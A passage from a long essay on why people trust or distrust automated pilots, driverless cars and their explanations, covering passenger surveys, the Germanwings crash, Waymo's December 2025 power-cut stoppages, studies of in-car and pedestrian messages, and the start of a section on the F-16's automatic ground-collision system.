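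Participants felt they understood doctors better than algorithms, and this made them less willing to use the algorithms. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing. Cadario and colleagues also placed Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. About 6.4% of viewers clicked when the advertisement briefly explained the algorithm, compared with 3.3% when it did not. Clicking on an advertisement does not show that someone would trust a diagnosis, but the result shows that the effect also occurs outside questionnaires. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* describes a similar pattern in hospital pharmacies, where patients felt they understood an AI service for preparing intravenous drugs less well than a human one, and trusted it less.

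In Undark's *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots*, the aviation researchers Stephen Rice and Scott Winter write that people think pilots fly by hand much more than they do. The average pilot of a Boeing or Airbus airliner flies manually for three to six minutes per flight, which is at most 5% of a two-hour flight. Passengers who say they trust the pilot are therefore relying on the autopilot for most of the trip, often without realising how much.

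Even the pilot may not know why she made a decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed psychology experiments in which people could not accurately report what had influenced them. In one, by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely moved toward the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion and did not notice that it had changed.

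Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. Such explanations are right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible. A pilot who diverts because of smoke in the cabin can probably give the true reason, but a pilot who continues a bad approach because she is tired and close to home may sincerely give a different one.

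These findings weaken the claim that people know how experts reach decisions more than the claim that people know what experts want. Cadario and colleagues' participants were poor at explaining how a doctor examines a mole, but they were presumably right that the doctor wanted to find any cancer. Similarly, a passenger can predict that a pilot will try to avoid a crash without knowing how he judges a crosswind. Even this modest prediction is very useful in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed, provided that the pilot does want to survive.

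### Germanwings 9525 and the limits of shared fate

"Shared fate", the knowledge that the pilot will die too if the aircraft crashes, is often said to reassure passengers, but it did not protect those on Germanwings flight 9525. On 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and let the aircraft fly into a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later. All 150 people on board died.

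The co-pilot had hidden a serious mental illness from his employer. A passenger could not have predicted what he was going to do from his earlier flying, and anyone who guessed his reasons from their own would have been completely wrong. The autopilot was no safeguard, because it followed the altitude he had set.

Cases like this are extremely rare, so nearly every pilot still wants to land safely, but airlines do not depend on that desire alone. Within days of the crash, the European aviation regulator recommended keeping at least two people in the cockpit at all times. Stewart and Harris (2019) held four focus groups in Britain for *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, and every group brought up the crash. Participants took it as a reason to want a second pilot. Stewart and Harris noted that automation able to take over from a rogue pilot could prevent such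 a crash, but it would have to judge correctly which pilots were rogue.

Wanting to live also does not make anyone competent. The captain of the China Airlines 747 had every reason to save his aircraft but failed to notice it rolling over. Philip Ross, quoted in The Dish's *This Is Your Cockpit Speaking …* (2011), pointed out that people trust many professionals who share none of their danger. Restaurants do not employ food tasters, and defence lawyers do not go to jail with convicted clients. He thought demonstrated competence was usually enough to earn trust, and that autopilots had shown a good deal of it.

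His examples are weaker than they look, because a chef whose food poisons customers may lose the restaurant and a lawyer who keeps losing may run out of clients. Both have something at stake, even if it is not their lives, while an autopilot has nothing. But *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes that examiners of software can ignore some human weaknesses, such as aggression, impulsiveness and a big ego. Software also does not get drunk or depressed. Replacing a pilot removes some reasons for confidence and some reasons for concern, so the fact that software does not fear death does not settle which is safer.

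### Unexpected errors

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that driving software that passes a hard test generally can't be assumed to pass an easier one. Most people would expect a human driver who can stop safely with 20 metres to spare to manage with 40. Engineers often reason the same way about machines and test them under the hardest conditions, but this works only if the software's actions depend consistently on how dangerous the situation is. Researchers who tested eight autopilots in four types of scenario therefore included a category of "irrational" safety failures, for software that fails an easier case after passing a harder one.

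People also misjudge where language models will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked again. They used 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task, to build a statistical model of how people generalise from one answer to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable language models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

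Their hypothetical case shows how a better machine can produce worse results. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type.

| | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can answer | 100 | 200 |
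| Questions people give it | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

People correctly see that the weaker model can only do arithmetic. They assume the stronger one can do all mathematics, because a person who knew multivariable calculus would also know simpler mathematics. The stronger model then gets a third of its questions wrong, even though it can answer everything the weaker one can.

Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the measured effects are out of date, and choosing questions for a chatbot is not much like boarding an aircraft. But the mechanism can still apply to capable machines, because a system that rarely fails can fail where people don't expect it to. It can also lead to too much trust rather than distrust, as Vafa and colleagues found with the larger models. A person who recognises this tendency has a reason for caution that most people in the experiment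 apparently didn't act on.

Human errors can also be surprising. The crew that flew into the Everglades had the skill to fly an airliner, but all of them forgot the much easier task of watching the altitude. Their mistake seems natural because everyone has been distracted, but a passenger boarding that evening could not have predicted it any better than a software fault. People probably overestimate how predictable human errors are because those errors are easy to understand afterwards.

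Experience with millions of people helps more than the feeling of understanding them. Airlines know that crews get tired, fixate on one problem and hesitate to correct a captain, and have procedures for each. They know much less about how a new kind of machine fails. This gap will narrow as airlines gain experience with the machines, although a software update can introduce a fault no one has seen before.

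### How far a long record answers the argument

The conclusion that the same record supports less confidence in a machine is much stronger for a two-hour test than for hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Let u be the share of miles on which something unusual happens. The overall crash rate is:

overall rate = (1 − u) × rate on ordinary miles + u × rate on unusual miles

A short driving test measures only how well a driver handles ordinary conditions. Long experience with other licensed drivers gives a reasonable idea of how a human applicant will handle unusual ones, but a new machine's failure rate in those conditions could be almost anything.

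A fleet that drives on public roads for years meets unusual situations as often as they occur there, so its overall crash rate already includes them. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose that 1% of Waymo's miles were unusual and that all of its injury crashes happened on them. The rate on those miles would be 67 per million, about 18 times the human average. A passenger whose trips had the same mix of ordinary and unusual miles would still face an overall rate of 0.67, whether or not she could have predicted where the errors would fall.

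It does matter if her trip is different, for instance because her taxi company has just expanded to a snowy city. She then once again has to guess how an unfamiliar kind of driver will behave in the new conditions.

Pilotless airliners have no such record. Today's autopilots fly with people who can correct them, so the excellent safety record of airliners reflects the performance of pilots and autopilots together. It does not show how many autopilot failures would have been fatal without a pilot to take over. The argument from shared reasoning therefore gives a passenger better grounds for refusing a pilotless airliner today than for refusing a Waymo in a city where Waymos have driven for years.

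### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think people demand too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and they worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Findings by Nisbett and Wilson and by Cadario and colleagues support that worry.

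In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises and opposes it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Pilots and machines may be equally opaque in how they make decisions, since nobody can inspect a brain or a large neural network in useful detail. People probably understand a pilot's aims better, because they can usually guess other people's aims correctly. But even if pilots and machines were equally opaque overall, they might not need equal scrutiny. A doctor who doesn't know exactly how either an old drug or a new one works can reasonably ask for more information about the new one, because decades of use have already shown what the old one does.

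In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a limited double standard of transparency for people and algorithms. They give two arguments against a single standard and identify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms.

It is reasonable to ask for more transparency from machines than from human pilots if it is easier to get and protects more people. One software flaw can affect a whole fleet, as Waymo's school bus problem showed. Engineers can also replay a machine's sensor data and run the same software through the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a pilot.

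Shariff and colleagues' participants wanted self-driving cars to crash less often than human drivers, which is different from wanting more evidence that the cars are safe. The cars' unfamiliar errors can justify some of the demand for fewer crashes while their stated safety is in doubt. Once good evidence has removed that doubt, those errors no longer justify preferring a human driver who is more likely to crash.

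### Experiments with airline passengers

Passengers want more than a mind like their own in control, since they are less happy with a human pilot on the ground than with one in the cockpit. Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, asked people how they would feel about flights with a human pilot on board, an autopilot or a pilot controlling the aircraft remotely. Both Americans and Indians were more negative about the autopilot and the remote pilot than about the pilot on board, though Indians had less extreme views.

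People's objections to remote pilots suggest that shared fate matters to them despite its limits, since a remote pilot reasons like a passenger but does not share her fate. People may also object for more practical reasons. A remote pilot can't smell smoke or feel a vibration, and loses control if the radio link fails. One of Stewart and Harris's participants said that Wi-Fi fails all the time. But others in the same focus groups found remote control reassuring as a backup to the single pilot on board, so people may object to remote control mainly when nobody on board could take over.

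Participants in Rice and colleagues' experiment were also more negative when they imagined themselves or their own child on the flight than when they imagined a colleague. The aircraft and its pilot were the same in each case, so how well participants could predict the pilot cannot explain the difference. They seem to have been more cautious because they had more to lose.

Fog and darkness make passengers more wary of autopilots. For *From Fear to Trust*, a 2024 poster, Wynns and Amir asked 885 people how safe they would feel in 12 air travel situations. Some participants read that a human pilot was flying, some that an autopilot was, and some read neither. The aversion to autopilots appeared in particular conditions, including night, fog and haze. In two more studies about an airliner landing at night in fog, with 1,191 and 1,240 participants, people again felt less safe with the autopilot.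 Anxiety, education and experience of air travel made no detectable difference to this effect.

Wynns and Amir point out that autopilots have proven safety advantages in these conditions. An automatic landing system follows radio signals, so it works even when the runway is not visible. Crews generally have to use one in the thickest fog in which airliners are allowed to land.

Imagining themselves in the cockpit helps passengers understand a human pilot, but it may mislead them about an autopilot. Because fog would blind them, they may suppose that it also handicaps the autopilot. A participant in another experiment worried about rain on a pilotless flight because "it would be harder to see." One comment proves little, but if the mistake is common, some distrust of machines comes from assuming that they are more like people than they are.

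In that experiment, reported in *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018) asked 161 Americans and 137 Indians about a pilotless airliner with a backup pilot on the ground. Both groups were less willing to fly in bad weather and strong wind. Americans were generally unwilling except in perfect conditions, while Indians were generally willing except in the worst. The researchers did not ask about the same weather with a human pilot, so some participants may simply have disliked flying through snow. Wynns and Amir's comparison with a human pilot is better evidence that fog makes people averse to autopilots in particular.

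The participants' comments fit the argument from shared reasoning fairly well. When participants described the disadvantages of an autopilot, 54% of the Americans' comments and 80% of the Indians' concerned the lack of a human pilot, especially in an emergency or unforeseen situation. When they described the advantages, 64% of the Americans' comments and 43% of the Indians' mentioned less human error and fatigue. People seem to want a machine to do the routine work and a person to handle surprises. Silence was not a leading concern, but it bothered at least one participant, who missed having a human to tell passengers what was going on.

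Describing the same autopilot differently can make people feel safer. In their final study, with 1,208 participants, Wynns and Amir told some people that the human pilot and the autopilot worked as a team. Those people felt safer than the ones who read only that an autopilot was flying. They also worried less about an inattentive pilot, which Wynns and Amir think explains the effect. The description is accurate, since pilots do set and supervise the autopilot, but it gives people no better reason to trust a particular crew. The China Airlines flight also had a human-machine team, and its crew missed what was happening.

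Passengers do not fully trust human pilots either. After their focus groups, Stewart and Harris surveyed 117 people about airliners with one pilot and more automation. Among the 109 whose answers they could analyse, 45.9% were willing to take a short flight on such a plane, 5.5% might be and 48.6% were not. The best predictor of willingness was how people felt about the pilot's state, including fatigue, health and workload. Trust in the technology came next, followed by ticket price and the airline's reputation.

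The participants were a convenience sample of British passengers, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. But their concerns show that trust in "the pilot" is partly trust in two people who watch each other. Focus group members worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, get drunk or make a mistake that nobody caught. One called the second pilot's role "sense checking". Passengers who were confident they could predict any human pilot would have less reason to want a second one.

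Fully pilotless airliners are even less popular. In a 2018 study by Rice and Winter, just under 30% of Americans said they would fly on one, and about 60% said they would not. Stewart and Harris cite surveys that found 10.5% willing in 2003 and 34.8% in 2015, which they take as a sign that attitudes are changing. The trend is uncertain, because the surveys asked different people different questions and the 2018 figure is lower than the 2015 one.

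It is also unclear whether people's distrust of pilotless aircraft is a cause or a result of thinking them dangerous. *Passenger acceptance of AI-controlled flight operations* (Durmuşçelebi, 2026) surveyed 258 people and found that those who trusted AI-controlled flights more saw less risk in them. The statistical model treats trust as the cause, but a survey taken at one time cannot rule out the reverse. No passenger has flown on an AI-controlled airliner, so participants could not check their trust or their sense of risk against experience.

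### Who can answer for a machine

Even if passengers could predict an autopilot perfectly, some philosophers would hesitate to say that they trusted it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. People who trust depend on another's good will and can feel betrayed if it is missing, while those who merely rely can only be disappointed. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could tell the time by his regular daily habits. If Kant had slept in, his neighbours might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them.

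Baier uses "trust" more narrowly than pollsters and psychologists, who usually measure willingness to be vulnerable. In her sense, a passenger can trust a pilot but can only rely on an autopilot. A pilot who turns up drunk has wronged the passenger, but an autopilot that fails has wronged nobody, because it never had good or ill will toward the passenger.

The difference matters most after something goes wrong. A pilot can explain what he did, admit that he should have turned back, and lose his licence. The Scientific American essay similarly argues that people expect others to act both predictably and as they should, and that a human driver can justify a hard choice in a way that a driverless car's AI cannot.

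Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a problem for this view only if answering for an action means correctly reporting its causes. Often it means accepting a standard and committing to meet it next time, as a pilot does when he says he should have turned back. He can be sincere, and his commitment useful, even if he is wrong about why he kept going.

A manufacturer can do much of this for a machine. It can explain the design, pay the victims, accept a penalty and correct every vehicle at once. Airlines already take this role for pilots, who often die in the crashes they would have had to answer for. The airline's reputation affected how Stewart and Harris's participants felt about single-pilot flights, which suggests that passengers take such institutions into account. People also seem able to feel betrayed through a product, as in Koehler and Gershoff's smoke alarm experiment, where a company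 would have paid the damages.

A company is an imperfect substitute for a human pilot. Hundreds of engineers may have shaped the software, and perhaps none of them chose what it did on a particular night. The company may be unable to explain a neural network's decision, or may decline to on legal advice. It also has a commercial interest in appearing to care, which makes its goodwill hard to judge, although the same is true of an airline. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

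Whether a company can fill the role therefore depends largely on the law. Franklin and colleagues found that people blame automated vehicles for crashes, but a car cannot pay damages or lose its livelihood. If the law makes the manufacturer liable whenever its car is driving itself, passengers know who must answer for a crash. But if the law splits liability among the manufacturer, the owner and a software supplier, each can blame the others. The Americans who told YouGov that unclear liability was a disadvantage of driverless taxis had a reasonable concern.

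## What happens when a machine explains itself

When a power cut darkened about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) reported that videos of them spread on social media. Many of the cars were waiting for staff to answer a request, but they looked broken. An explanation would have solved only part of the trouble they caused.

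### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported in March that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

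Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic, and after more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself. At about 5 pm, requests began arriving faster than staff could handle them, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55.

The company said its cars had crossed the dark intersections without incident. Slotkin's 2026 essay, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that nobody crashed or was hurt.

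The city counted other kinds of harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport. Another Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

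Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin that the difficulty "isn't a performance problem; it's an interpretation problem." This fairly describes a car that pauses for three minutes and drives on while puzzled people film it. It is wrong about the ambulance, because explaining the delay would not have cleared the road. Crash rates also leave out delays in care, such as a patient's extra 40-minute wait.

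Better information would probably have helped most at the hotline. A dispatcher who knew which cars were about to move could have sent crews around the others. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's incident manager accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Starting that July, a California law was due to require a person to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Waymo's main fix, which had little to do with explaining, was to let staff mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and have less reason to stop. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that other traffic jams followed, including one on the Fourth of July in which several cars ran out of battery, and that a congressman proposed a federal law on hotlines and training for emergency crews.

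### A stationary car that gave no reason

Slotkin is the neurosurgeon who compared delaying driverless cars to withholding a successful treatment. In January 2026, a month after he published that argument, he was alone in the back of a Waymo in San Francisco when the car moved toward the right lane and stopped behind a construction dumpster. The traffic light turned green, but it did not move. A driver behind went around it.

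The screen showed that the car was tracking the dumpster, but not why the car was waiting or what it would do next. Eventually the car pulled around the dumpster, and just afterwards a remote agent spoke to Slotkin. He still doesn't know whether the agent had helped or the software had found a way around on its own.

He knew the safety figures better than almost any other passenger, yet he writes that he did not think of them during the ride. He found it hard to stop feeling that the car was broken. This is one man's experience, but it fits the idea that safety averages do little to reassure someone who is wondering about the ride they are on.

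It also shows that operating transparency can be partial. Slotkin could see what the car had detected, which he needed least because the dumpster was in plain view. He could not see the car's plan or any sign of its uncertainty. Waymo already has ways to supply both. Its filing describes an in-car screen and support staff who contact passengers when the software detects an interrupted trip. The staff contacted Slotkin too late to explain anything.

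### A voice, a name and a reason

People can trust a car more when it has a voice, even if the voice adds no information. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest used the same automated car with a name, Iris, and a woman's recorded voice. The people in the unnamed automated car heard nearly the same script from an experimenter.

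People trusted Iris more than the unnamed version and blamed Iris less for an unavoidable crash caused by another driver. The two cars drove identically, so the extra trust came from the presentation.

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) had 64 participants drive a simulated car that sometimes braked automatically. Just before it braked, some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

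Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the car's action, which also improved their driving. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A likely explanation is that people can already feel a car braking, so announcing it takes up their attention without adding information, while "obstacle ahead" alerts them to something they may have missed. Slotkin's screen had the opposite fault. He could already see the obstacle but not the system's decision, and the screen showed him only the obstacle.

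A message could make these drivers safer because they could still steer, but it can seldom do that for a passenger in a driverless taxi.

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du and colleagues (2019) tested 32 people in a simulator and found that they trusted an automated car more when it explained itself before acting than when it did so afterwards. Their anxiety did not differ detectably between the two conditions.

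### When a car should speak

A car that announces everything becomes tiresome. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared that approach with a more selective one. Its 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as front-seat passengers in a simulated driverless car. On one set of rides, a recorded voice described every event immediately. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

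| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective voice | Trust, voice always on | Trust, selective voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 5.29 | 4.63 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | At once | 5.88 | 5.56 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.73 | 5.00 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.44 | 4.88 |
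| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.29 | 4.98 |

The selective voice was much less disruptive than the constant one, with an average interruption rating of 2.14 instead of 3.71. People also found it less useful, because it left things out. Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.96 for the selective voice and 4.95 for the constant one.

Two opposite effects probably produced that tie. For the three important events (the first three in the table), trust averaged 5.30 with the constant voice and 5.06 with the selective one. For the minor events, it averaged 4.59 with the constant voice and 4.86 with the selective one. No single row shows a statistically clear difference, but the effect of the selective voice differed significantly between important and minor events. People seem to want a car to mention important events, such as a pedestrian, but not minor ones, such as a slowdown.

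The trust question covered the decision to speak or stay silent, not the car's driving. On a broader set of trust questions, the selective voice scored 5.08 and the constant one 4.66, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody rode in a completely silent car, so the experiment cannot show whether speech raises trust.

Participants who distrusted driverless cars beforehand were the least happy with the selective voice. The correlation between a person's initial trust and how much the selective voice improved their trust rating was 0.72, which is high for this kind of study. A company that tunes its messages to its regular passengers may therefore provide too few messages for the nervous people it hopes to win over. One participant suggested letting passengers choose a quieter setting.

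Hamid and colleagues measured annoyance over about an hour, but people may take weeks to stop listening. A commuter who takes two rides a day and hears six messages on each will hear about 360 in a month. If only one matters, such as a warning to get out on the side away from traffic, she may well miss it, as crews miss a real alarm among false ones.

Annoyance can also turn people against a device that works. Victor reminded Slotkin of a 1974 American rule requiring a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seatbelts. A heavy grocery bag on the front seat could trigger it. Drivers hated the device so much that Congress banned the requirement within a year.

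### Messages to pedestrians

People outside a driverless car also lose a source of information. At a crossing without lights, pedestrians often rely on a driver's glance or wave, and several designers have proposed replacing these with a display on the car. Some displays show what the car is doing ("Braking"), while others show an instruction for the pedestrian ("Walk").

Such displays help when there is only one stream of cars to watch. For *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues had 45 people each cross in front of two lanes of driverless cars 18 times in virtual reality. People waited an average of 11.7 seconds before stepping out when no car had a display, and 7.6 to 9.5 seconds when the cars in one lane had displays, depending on the lane and the wording.

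With displays in both lanes, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with no displays, and rated the task as more mentally demanding. The eye-tracking results suggest distraction, though a longer wait can also reflect care. When only the far lane had displays, pedestrians who had not yet entered the near lane spent between 27% and 34% of their looking time on far-lane cars, up from 17%.

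The more dangerous problem arose when cars in the far lane gave way but cars in the near lane did not. A pedestrian could read "Walk" on a far car and pay too little attention to a near one. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they looked and waited for less time than people normally did in comparable crossings without the conflicting display. The "Walk" display misled people more often than "Braking" did.

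Both messages were accurate about the car that displayed them, but "Walk" is also advice about the whole road, most of which that car doesn't control. To avoid the mistake, designers should probably limit the display to the car's own behaviour, as "Braking" does, even though participants rated the "Walk" type as more useful. The participants were all between 20 and 28, and children or older people might read the displays differently.

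### An aircraft that announces its own landing

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands when the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It gives air traffic controllers the aircraft's route and its plan to land, according to NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport*.

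Garmin designed separate messages for passengers who may know nothing about flying. The cockpit screens show the aircraft on a map, with the destination, the time left and the remaining fuel. They also show passengers how to talk to a controller. A voice explains in plain language what to expect.

Garmin confirmed that its Autoland system landed an aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, on 20 December 2025, the day of the San Francisco power cut (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). The company called it the system's first use in an emergency (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*).

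The aircraft, a twin-engined King Air, had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen with two pilots aboard. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. The Federal Aviation Administration said the pilot had lost contact with controllers. AOPA wrote that, according to fire officials, nobody needed medical treatment.

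Autoland's messages therefore reached controllers while they were not hearing from the crew. The controllers had good reason to rely on Autoland's route, because the software that chose it was also flying the plane.

Equipment can only infer the pilots' condition from signs such as a lack of response. People can make the same inference and get it wrong. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially gave the pilot's incapacitation as the reason for the landing, but a later update explained that the crew had made a conscious decision.

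The contrast with San Francisco is not quite fair to Waymo, because controllers near Denver received one aircraft's plans over a radio system built for the purpose, while San Francisco's dispatchers were trying to find out about hundreds of cars by phone. Who gets the message matters. Autoland notifies controllers, who can clear a runway, that a takeover has already begun, whereas a cue on the F-16's display shows the pilot that one is near. A single landing cannot show whether any of this makes people trust the system more.

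### True reports and plausible stories

People sometimes accept an explanation that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

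The empty reason had no effect when the favour was larger. When the request was for 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. People apparently listened to the content of the reason once it mattered to them.

Software can also gain people's trust with empty explanations. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested an app that recommended food. Thirty people saw a real explanation, an empty one or none, and they trusted the app about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one. The sample was tiny and a bad meal suggestion is not very dangerous, so passengers in a car that had stopped on a railway crossing might be less willing to accept an empty explanation.

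Wrong explanations lower trust when people can see that they are wrong. Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave 232 people simulated rides in which the car's explanations were sometimes wrong. The mistakes made people less comfortable and less confident in the car, and lowered their ratings of its driving even though the driving was the same in every case.

That reaction is sensible, because a car that describes the road wrongly may have perceived it wrongly. But it protects passengers only from errors they can check. A passenger can see through the windscreen that there is no cyclist, but she can't see whether the car is really waiting for a remote worker or its software has crashed and the screen is showing a stock phrase.

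A true report depends on the state it describes, while a plausible story only has to fit the scene. If a car displays "waiting for confirmation" whenever, and only when, it has an unanswered request, the message is good evidence that somebody has yet to answer. A program that looked at Slotkin's camera images could have written that the car was waiting for a safe gap, without any access to what was holding the car back. Nisbett and Wilson found that people do something similar when they explain their own behaviour.

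One participant in Hamid and colleagues' experiment complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." That could be true of a real car, but in the experiment the researchers had scheduled the recorded messages in advance, so hearing one was not evidence of detection. Participants couldn't tell a scheduled message from one triggered by detection, and passengers in a real taxi couldn't either.

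Engineers can test a machine's explanation against its behaviour, which a passenger survey cannot do. Suppose a car stops and gives a dumpster as the reason. Engineers can remove the dumpster from the recorded sensor data and run the software again. If the car now drives on, the dumpster was at least part of the cause. If it still stops, the explanation may be false, but something else, such as a parked van just beyond the dumpster, may also have been enough to make the car stop. Engineers would then have to remove the van alone, then both objects, and continue with any other possible causes, which is slow work.

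### Telling calibrated trust from overtrust

Explanations change what experts do as well as how they feel. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to each play a ground operator who must quickly find new airports for six aircraft. A NASA program recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. Sometimes the pilots saw only the recommendation, sometimes they also saw the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55%, and sometimes they saw the reasons behind that figure too. They could always look up the underlying data.

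Pilots trusted the program least when it gave only a recommendation and most when it also gave the reasons. They looked up the underlying data 62 to 65% of the time when they saw only a recommendation, and 28 to 44% of the time when they also saw the chance of success. Adding the reasons made no detectable further difference to checking, though a study of 12 pilots could miss a small one. According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the program more often when it explained more, but the effect was not significant in the paper's statistical test.

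Seeing the program's rating of its own recommendation made pilots less likely to explore alternatives only when the rating was low-risk. In those cases, the share who explored other airports fell from 74% without the rating to 38% with it. When the program rated its recommendation as high-risk, about three quarters explored other options whether or not they could see the rating. The rating helped pilots focus their effort on the aircraft that seemed to need it, as good feedback should.

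But the experiment could not show whether the pilots trusted the program too much, because none of the recommendations was deliberately bad. The program always recommended the best option it could find, so a pilot who would have accepted any airport on the screen did as well as one who had judged the program correctly. The experiment with Iris has the same weakness, because the car always drove properly.

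A study can separate calibrated trust from overtrust only if the machine is sometimes wrong. The researchers can then measure:

discrimination = share of sound recommendations accepted − share of unsound recommendations accepted

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not, and researchers compare two styles of explanation with none.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
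|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Unsound recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points | 70 points |

In a study that used only sound recommendations, both explanations would score 90%. Including unsound ones shows that the reassuring explanation makes people more likely to accept recommendations but no better at spotting errors.

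Even the reassuring explanation might be worth having if errors did little harm. It prevents 16 needless rejections and causes four more bad acceptances, so it does net harm only if a bad acceptance is more than four times as harmful as a needless rejection. That is surely true of sending an airliner to an unsuitable runway, but probably not of accepting a slow route home.

Passengers in a driverless taxi have no recommendations to accept, but researchers could measure their trust by giving them a button that stops the car. Some simulated rides would go well and others would contain a fault, such as a failure to detect cyclists. The car would explain itself on half the rides of each kind. If the explanations made people press the button less on good rides but no less on faulty ones, they would have improved calibration. If people pressed it less on both, some passengers would have lost a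 justified fear because of the explanations.

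## How open testing won pilots' trust in an automatic rescue system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. Many pilots opposed it for years. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014, and the pilots researchers have interviewed since then mostly accept it. One likely reason is that test pilots helped decide how late it should act.

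Fighter pilots often die when a working aircraft flies into the ground. A hard turn can make a pilot pass out, and a pilot who is disoriented or concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilots' deaths. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the automatic rescue system with the Air Force and NASA.

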